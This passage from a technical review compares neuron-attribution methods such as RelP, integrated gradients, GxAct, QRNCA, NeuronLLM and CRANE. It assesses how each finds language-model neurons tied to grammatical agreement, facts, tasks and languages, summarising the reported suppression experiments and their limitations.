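Yao and colleagues looked for a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". They tested for necessity and sufficiency, which differ slightly from faithfulness and completeness. Necessity is the share of the verb margin that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to their averages. Sufficiency is how far the margin moves toward its value on the altered prompt when only the circuit's activations are taken from that prompt. The rest of the model runs normally in both tests, so the researchers don't have to decide what counts as outside the circuit.

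The margin averages 3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on the altered ones. Averaging out the final circuit reduces the margin to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48 = 78\%$. Patching in its activations from the altered prompts moves the margin to −2.29, so its sufficiency is $(3.48 + 2.29)/6.96 = 83\%$.

The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb. Intervening on the same head and all the MLP neurons in the circuit's layers and positions gives only slightly higher scores of 83% and 88%, with about 6,000 times as many neurons. But the head alone gives 67% and 68%, so the neurons contribute a fairly small part of the result. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, the circuit's necessity was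 73% and its sufficiency 82%, so it isn't specific to the artificial sentences.

To check RelP, Yao and colleagues also ranked neurons using IG with eight steps. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 circuit neurons were in the top 35 of both lists. The overlap between the top 50 lists suggests that linearising the model didn't distort the top of the ranking. The positions of the 18 neurons are weaker evidence, because RelP helped to choose them. Yao and colleagues started with neurons that had high RelP scores, added a few found by other methods, and removed three that contributed little.

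The choice of reference activation made almost no difference to the ranking. The top 50 neurons were in the same order whether the reference was zero or the neuron's activation on the altered prompt, and 944 of the top 1,024 neurons were the same.

### Gradients blocked at later MLPs

When Yao and colleagues scored a neuron, they blocked the gradient through the MLPs in all other layers. This choice affects the scores more, because a neuron's score then includes only effects that travel through the residual stream and attention.

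Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the margin directly and also activates neuron B in a later MLP, which adds 2. With an unblocked gradient, A scores 3 and B scores 2. Both scores include B's output, so they sum to 5 even though the two neurons together contribute only 3. With the gradient blocked, A scores 1 and B scores 2, which sum to the correct total of 3. But B now ranks above A, even though suppressing A would remove the full 3 and suppressing B would remove only 2.

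Blocking therefore underrates neurons that affect the answer through later neurons, and a neuron that acts only this way scores zero. This could matter for subject-verb agreement, since Yao and colleagues found that MLPs help carry the subject's number from layer to layer. The neurons that first detect the number are the most likely to rank too low. The circuit also excludes the first MLP at the subject position, because averaging out that whole module badly damages the model's predictions. The circuit therefore gives little evidence about how the model first works out the number.

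Without the block, 42 of the top 50 neurons remained in the top 50, and all 18 circuit neurons stayed in the top 35. However, the two lists shared only 356 of their top 1,024 neurons. Yao and colleagues then took the effect that all 1,024 neurons added to that of the attention heads alone, and compared how much of it the top 16 could recover with and without blocking. For necessity, this was 51.7% with blocking and 54.9% without it, and for sufficiency it was 64.6% and 66.3%. Blocking therefore makes little difference for a small circuit, but it greatly changes a long list of contributing neurons.

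### Neuron communities and coverage

Both agreement studies chose the task first and then looked for neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, reversed this order. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, and scored each MLP neuron at the last token by

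$$\left|\,a_k\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_k}\right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the token the model considers most likely. This is the absolute value of GxAct. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. They call these groups communities and limit them to 128 neurons.

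They then tested the communities on new prompts by suppressing neurons at the last token. To measure the change, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A community explains a prompt if, within some set of its layers, it passes three tests:

- Suppressing the community changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
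- Suppressing all the other MLP neurons in those layers leaves the prediction nearly intact, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Suppressing the community and the other neurons together changes the prediction by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter in the first place.

In the last two tests, they leave 17 "always on" neurons active, because these rank near the top on more than 20% of prompts.

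Coverage is the share of prompts that at least one community explains. It was 10.3% overall, 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers at once, and 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve.

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", suppressing six of its neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping these six neurons, along with four always-on neurons, and suppressing all other MLP neurons in the same six layers gave a median of only 0.053. The six neurons can largely compensate for the loss of any one of them. With the other MLP neurons in those layers suppressed, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

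Ranking neurons by suppressing them one at a time would have missed all of these neurons in this setting. GxAct can still find them because each one only has to rank in the top five of its layer. Saturation can shrink a neuron's score without changing its rank if it shrinks the other scores in the layer by a similar factor.

A prompt counts toward coverage even if the community explains the contribution of only one layer, while attention, the other layers and all earlier token positions work normally. Coverage therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the communities explain. It also doesn't show how many of the important neurons a method found, since there is no complete list to compare against. Coverage could be low because the prediction depends on many neurons or because the clustering failed to group the right ones. The search excludes the last two layers, which contain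 several of the highest-scoring neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit.

Some prompts also pass by chance, because there are thousands of communities and many sets of layers to test. Shuffling neurons between communities, while keeping each community's size and layers, still gave about 3% coverage.

### Separating the gradient from the activation

Shilov and colleagues also tested which part of the score matters. On a smaller set of one million prompts, they changed the gradient's target or the activation factor and rebuilt the communities each time. The table shows coverage from the first 10,000 communities on the 852,263 prompts common to all runs.

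| Activation factor | Gradient target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Log probability of the top token | 9.94% |
| Activation | Log probability of the actual next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation | Margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Standardised activation | Log probability of the top token | 9.04% |
| None | Log probability of the top token | 6.31% |
| Activation | None | 2.72% |
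| Activation times output-vector length | None | 2.74% |
| Standardised activation | None | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | – | 2.91% |

Activation alone did no better than the shuffled communities. The gradient alone outperformed them by 3.4 points, and multiplying it by the activation increased that lead to 7.0 points.

Ranking by gradient alone places a neuron with an activation of 0.01 and a derivative of 2 above one with an activation of 3 and a derivative of 0.5. But by the Taylor estimate, suppressing the first neuron changes the target by about 0.02, while suppressing the second changes it by about 1.5.

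Activation alone seems to fail because it lacks information about the answer. If the problem were that the same neurons have large activations on every prompt, making communities hard to separate, standardising should fix it, because it compares each activation with the neuron's usual range. Coverage stayed at 2.53% after standardising.

The comparison still favours GxAct in some ways, partly because the tests suppress neurons and GxAct is the only kind of score in the table that estimates the effect of suppression. The log probability may also have beaten the margin because the KL divergence covers the whole distribution, while the margin depends on only two tokens. Each method also affects which prompts its communities are tested on, since Shilov and colleagues test a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons is in the top five for its layer.

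The experiment doesn't include AttnLRP or RACE. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector resembles one term of RACE's evidence. But RACE also accounts for how each neuron's output combines with those of the other neurons in its module, and it averages over many observations instead of selecting neurons prompt by prompt.

### Why gradients suit these tasks

The agreement studies use pairs of prompts that share their grammar and nearly all their words. Neurons that handle English or sentence structure have similar activations on both prompts, so they get low scores when one prompt is the reference for the other. This removes much of what could distort the ranking. Arora and colleagues also scored neurons from the original prompts alone, with a reference of zero, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG.

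The attribution target may matter more than the reference. Even without an altered prompt, using the margin between "is" and "are" as the target cancels anything that promotes both verbs equally, so the gradient reflects only what favors one verb over the other. The circuit tests measure the same margin. Shilov and colleagues use neither pairs nor a second token in their main score, but they also match the target to the test, because the log probability and the KL divergence both concern the same next-token prediction.

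The answer is also a single token, so one backward pass can trace everything that led to it, and the test ends before the model writes anything else. In a long answer, suppressing a neuron can change an early word, and every later word then depends on a different text. A gradient computed on the original text can't account for that change, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative. For example, a neuron might make the model more likely to start a Python solution with a loop instead of a recursive function. Its scores on the later tokens measure how it affects the loop the model wrote, and they can't show whether the recursive version would have worked.

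## Searches for neurons tied to facts, languages and tasks

Each agreement circuit explains one grammatical choice. Other researchers look for neurons that matter across many prompts that state the same fact, use the same language or belong to the same task. They score neurons on each prompt and also need a rule for deciding which high-scoring neurons are tied to what the prompts share, and this rule often matters as much as the score.

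### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for neurons that express individual facts in BERT-base, which has 36,864 MLP neurons. They wrote several fill-in-the-blank prompts for each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and worded each prompt differently. They then scored the neurons at the blank by applying integrated gradients (IG), starting from zero activation, to the probability of the correct answer.

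On each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred on most prompts for the same fact. They first required a neuron to recur on 70% of the prompts, then adjusted that percentage until facts had two to five neurons on average. Requiring recurrence should remove neurons that respond to one wording. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure with the raw activation as the score.

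| Measure | IG | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after suppression | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability after doubling the activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Low overlap between unrelated facts counted as evidence of specificity, because a neuron that expresses Ireland's capital shouldn't also appear on the list for a footballer's birthplace. With activation as the score, nearly half of a fact's neurons also appeared on the list for an unrelated fact, compared with about 2% with IG. Low overlap isn't enough by itself, since two random lists of four neurons would share almost none, but the suppression results show that the neurons IG found also affect the answer.

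The recurrence rule barely helps the activation baseline, because a neuron with a large activation on all text easily recurs on every prompt for a fact. Using sentences from the web, Dai and colleagues found that the baseline's neurons had an average activation of 2.47 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 2.24 on random sentences. For the neurons found with IG, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02.

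Even with integrated gradients, two facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of their neurons. Some of the shared neurons may handle capitals in general rather than Dublin specifically. The recurrence rule can't remove them because every prompt for a fact expresses the same relation.

### The same search applied to grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same search to find neurons for grammatical number in BERT. The prompts left out a determiner, as in "Carl cures ___ horses", where the answer is "those" rather than "that". One neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that".

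Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "several" and "multiple", which were not part of the search. However, it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is correct). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect patterns of word co-occurrence rather than a rule of grammar.

The effects were also too small to change many answers. Across four sets of agreement sentences, editing the neurons reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, in one case from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits based on knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

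These results are evidence against the claim that a few MLP neurons store a fact, but weaker evidence against the attribution scores. When the answer token is a determiner, a good method should find neurons that affect determiners. A neuron can also contribute substantially to an answer without being able to change which token is most likely. If an answer has a probability of 0.9, a relative drop of 29% leaves it at 0.64, which is still higher than the probability of any other token.

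Niu and colleagues found the neurons for facts and for grammar in the same top layers, and suggest that both may depend on one mechanism. The search method may contribute to this pattern. Dai and colleagues score neurons only at the blank, so they miss any neuron that retrieves the fact at the word "Ireland" and whose output reaches the blank through attention. *Knowledge Localization* also criticises the theory for neglecting attention, and for assuming too rigidly that a fact has a few fixed neurons.

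### Log-probability increase and the size of activations

IG takes many backward passes, so Yu and Ananiadou looked for a score that needs none. They measure how much a neuron's output raises the answer's log probability when added to the residual stream:

$$\text{score}_k = \log p(y \mid r + a_k w_k) - \log p(y \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream just before the MLP adds its update, and $p(y \mid v)$ is the probability the answer $y$ would have if the model multiplied the vector $v$ directly by its output matrix. The score measures only direct effects on the answer.

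They compared this score with seven others on 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each prompt they removed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. In the table, "rank" is the answer's position when the neuron's output vector is multiplied by the output matrix.

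| Score | Uses the answer | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | Yes | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability increase | Yes | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | Yes | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation size divided by rank | Yes | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| One divided by rank | Yes | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Output-vector length | No | 7.1% | 21.3% |
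| Activation size times output-vector length | No | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | No | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the neurons with the largest activations made the correct answer more likely on average. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing tokens. But dividing activation size by the answer's rank worked much better than using the rank alone, because a neuron that promotes the right token has little effect if it is barely active.

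Ranking neurons by log-probability increase also finds important ones in earlier layers than ranking by probability increase does. When Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the first layer's input to the final vector, the answer's log probability rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while its probability rose mainly over the last 20. In Llama-7B, ranking by probability increase therefore selected neurons only from layer 23 onward, while ranking by log-probability increase selected some as early as layer 17.

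Yu and Ananiadou search separately for neurons that affect the answer by activating other neurons. They compare each early neuron's output vector with the input vectors of the neurons that promote the answer. Removing the top 1,000 of these neurons from the shallower layers lowered the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. They did not compare their scores with those from gradient methods, which would cover both kinds of neuron at once.

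They also chose a new list of neurons for every prompt, and these lists varied a lot. In Llama-7B, only 13 neurons ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the prompts about languages, and 95 did so on more than half of the prompts about months. Most neurons that help with a particular answer are therefore not shared across its whole category.

### Long answers as multiple-choice questions

Each of these scores explains a single token, but many answers are longer. The usual solution is to add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, give the example of "France" split into "F", "ran" and "ce", and note that computing gradients over the whole sum takes a lot of computation.

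The sum also includes tokens that depend little on the answer's content. After "F" and "ran", the token "ce" is nearly certain, so its log probability has almost no gradient. In a full sentence, many tokens depend on grammar and style, so neurons that handle these get credit too. The model might also know the answer but word it differently from the reference text.

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turn each question into a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a letter, so the gradient only has to be computed for a single token. For example, the options for a biology question about the energy that electrons give up include "make glucose" and "produce ATP". The paper uses three prompt templates and shuffles the options so that the correct letter varies.

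Multiple choice gives the gradient a clear target, but it tests choosing an answer, which is a somewhat different ability from writing one. With "produce ATP" already in the prompt, the model only has to recognise it. Neurons that would retrieve the phrase from memory may therefore matter less, and neurons that connect an option to its letter may matter more.

### Discounting common neurons

The method of Chen and colleagues, QRNCA, starts with IG scores for the correct letter. For each question, it adds the scores from the three templates and divides by the total over all neurons. It then multiplies each neuron's score by

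$$\log\frac{N}{n_k + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n_k$ is the number on which neuron $k$ scores above a threshold. With 552 questions, a neuron found on five of them gets a factor of 4.52, while one found on 150 gets 1.30. The more common neuron needs an original score about 3.5 times as high to tie. QRNCA also removes any neuron found on more than 30% of the questions.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in Llama-2-7B on questions from six school subjects and on factual questions in six languages. They changed the selected neurons' activations and measured the average change in the correct answer's probability. The table gives the change on related questions divided by the change on unrelated ones after suppression.

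| Selection | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Highest activations | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge-neuron search, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without the discount | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA without removing common neurons | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 36.0 |

Without the discount, the gradient scores are hardly more specific to a school subject than raw activations. Most of the specificity comes from discounting and removing common neurons. The activation baseline had no such filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether activations would do as well with them.

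The common neurons show why the filters matter. When Chen and colleagues multiplied these neurons' output vectors by the output matrix, some promoted the letters "B" or "C" and others promoted punctuation or words like "and". A neuron that promotes "C" helps the model answer "C" but has nothing to do with biology. Reference-set filtering with Wikipedia text, as in RACE, could easily miss such neurons.

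A high ratio can also come from a very small effect on unrelated questions, so it doesn't show how much the neurons matter. In a separate test, suppressing or boosting QRNCA's neurons changed the model's answer on only 12.6% to 24.8% of questions, compared with 1.4% to 16.0% for the adapted knowledge-neuron search.

### Neurons that hinder the answer

Li and colleagues also use multiple choice, but they change the attribution target so that some of the letter neurons cancel out. Their method, NeuronLLM, explains the probability of the correct letter among the four options only:

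$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B} + e^{\ell_C} + e^{\ell_D}}$$

where $\ell$ is a letter's logit and $c$ is the correct letter. Suppose the four letters have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens share the remaining 0.60. A neuron that adds 1 to all four letters' logits raises the correct letter's ordinary probability from 0.20 to 0.32. Its probability among the four options stays at 0.5, so the neuron gets no credit for making the model answer with a letter.

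This target doesn't cancel out the score of a neuron that promotes only "A", so Li and colleagues ask each question three times with the options in different orders and add the scores. If the correct letters are A, C and D, such a neuron might score 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, for a total of 0.1. A neuron that supports the right option wherever it appears might score 0.2 each time, for a total of 0.6, though it would rank below the "A" neuron on the first version alone. Shuffling also reduces the influence of lucky guesses, since a model that guesses is unlikely to be right all three times.

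NeuronLLM selects both the neurons with the most positive scores, called "good" neurons, and those with the most negative scores, called "bad" neurons. It excludes any neuron that is good on one example but bad on another. To make the model worse at a task, Li and colleagues suppress the good neurons and double the activations of the bad ones. They chose the neurons from only five examples per task and tested them on 100 others. The tasks were recognising names, identifying phrases, classifying sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

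The table shows the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks, with 100 neurons changed in every row.

| Neurons changed | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM, good and bad | 51.4% | 54.2% | 33.0% |
| NeuronLLM, good only | 42.1% | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| NeuronLLM, bad only | 44.6% | 28.9% | 26.0% |
| Neurons common to several tasks | 38.5% | 53.0% | 14.5% |
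| QRNCA, adapted | 30.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Knowledge-neuron search | 12.8% | 23.7% | 5.4% |
| Highest activations | Accuracy rose | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The first row has an advantage because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result. The good neurons alone still did better than the earlier methods. The bad neurons had effects of similar size in the two LLaMA models, so Wang and colleagues discard neurons that can strongly influence the answer when they set negative GxAct and AttnLRP scores to zero.

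It is less clear that the neurons are specific to individual tasks. The neurons common to several tasks did nearly as much damage as the neurons chosen for each task in Baichuan, and about three quarters as much in LLaMA 2-7B. Li and colleagues report that, without the common neurons, the remaining ones mainly affect their own task, but the main results include the common neurons.

The remaining accuracy raises the same doubt. Calculated from the published figures, it averages about 26% in LLaMA 2-7B and 28% in Baichuan, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had lost the ability to connect options with letters, and always answered "A", would score about the same. This explanation fits LLaMA 2-13B less well, since it still averaged about 40%. Testing the damaged models with questions that require written answers would show whether they had lost the task itself.

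### Language neurons ranked by AttnLRP

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, use AttnLRP to look for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. They treat each column of the MLP's weight matrices as a neuron. For every text sample, they add up a neuron's relevance over all tokens, which gives each neuron a distribution of scores for each language. They then measure the kurtosis of that distribution:

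$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $R$ is the neuron's relevance, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others, after normalising within each layer.

CRANE's use of kurtosis is a strange way to find neurons that a whole language depends on. Kurtosis is high when most scores are close together and a few are extreme. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one sample in 100 and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the samples and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 1. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or reversing every sign leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so CRANE ignores how much a neuron contributes and whether it helps or hinders. It favours neurons that matter occasionally, whereas RACE favours steady contributors.

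Le and Li tested the selected neurons by suppressing them and measuring accuracy on exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval) and on reading comprehension in Vietnamese (Belebele). They compared CRANE's neurons with random ones and with those chosen by LAPE, which selects neurons by how likely they are to be active in each language.

| Neurons suppressed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
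|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
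| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

To summarise specificity, they use a score called LangSpec-F1. If $\Delta$ is the drop in the target language, $\Delta'$ the largest drop in another language and $S$ the original accuracy, the score is the harmonic mean of

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta}{S}$$

The neurons CRANE finds for Vietnamese lower accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 points in English. Precision is $14.9/25.5 = 0.58$, recall is $14.9/37.2 = 0.40$ and the score is 0.47.

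Le and Li also asked open questions in each language and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The next table gives LangSpec-F1 for both tests.

| Target language | CRANE, multiple choice | Random, multiple choice | CRANE, open questions | Random, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

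LAPE scored at most 0.11 on either test. Suppressing its neurons did less damage than suppressing random ones on all nine multiple-choice comparisons, so choosing neurons by activation again failed to find ones the model depends on. CRANE's neurons clearly matter more, but the evidence that they are specific to a language is weak. Suppressing the Vietnamese neurons hurt English about as much as suppressing the English neurons did. Suppressing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese the least, and random neurons scored higher for Chinese than CRANE's did.

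The results also depend heavily on the test. The Vietnamese neurons look the most specific with multiple choice and the least specific with open questions, while the reverse is nearly true for Chinese. The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret because the intact model scores only about 10 points above guessing in Chinese and 12 in Vietnamese, which leaves little room for its accuracy to fall.

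CRANE and LAPE differ in both the score and the statistic used to compare languages, so CRANE's advantage can't be attributed to AttnLRP alone. Applying the same kurtosis rule to activations or GxAct scores would separate the effects of the score and the statistic. The type of test also varies with the language, so neurons that handle reading comprehension could appear to be Vietnamese neurons. Belebele has the same questions in 122 language variants, so using it for all three languages would remove this problem.
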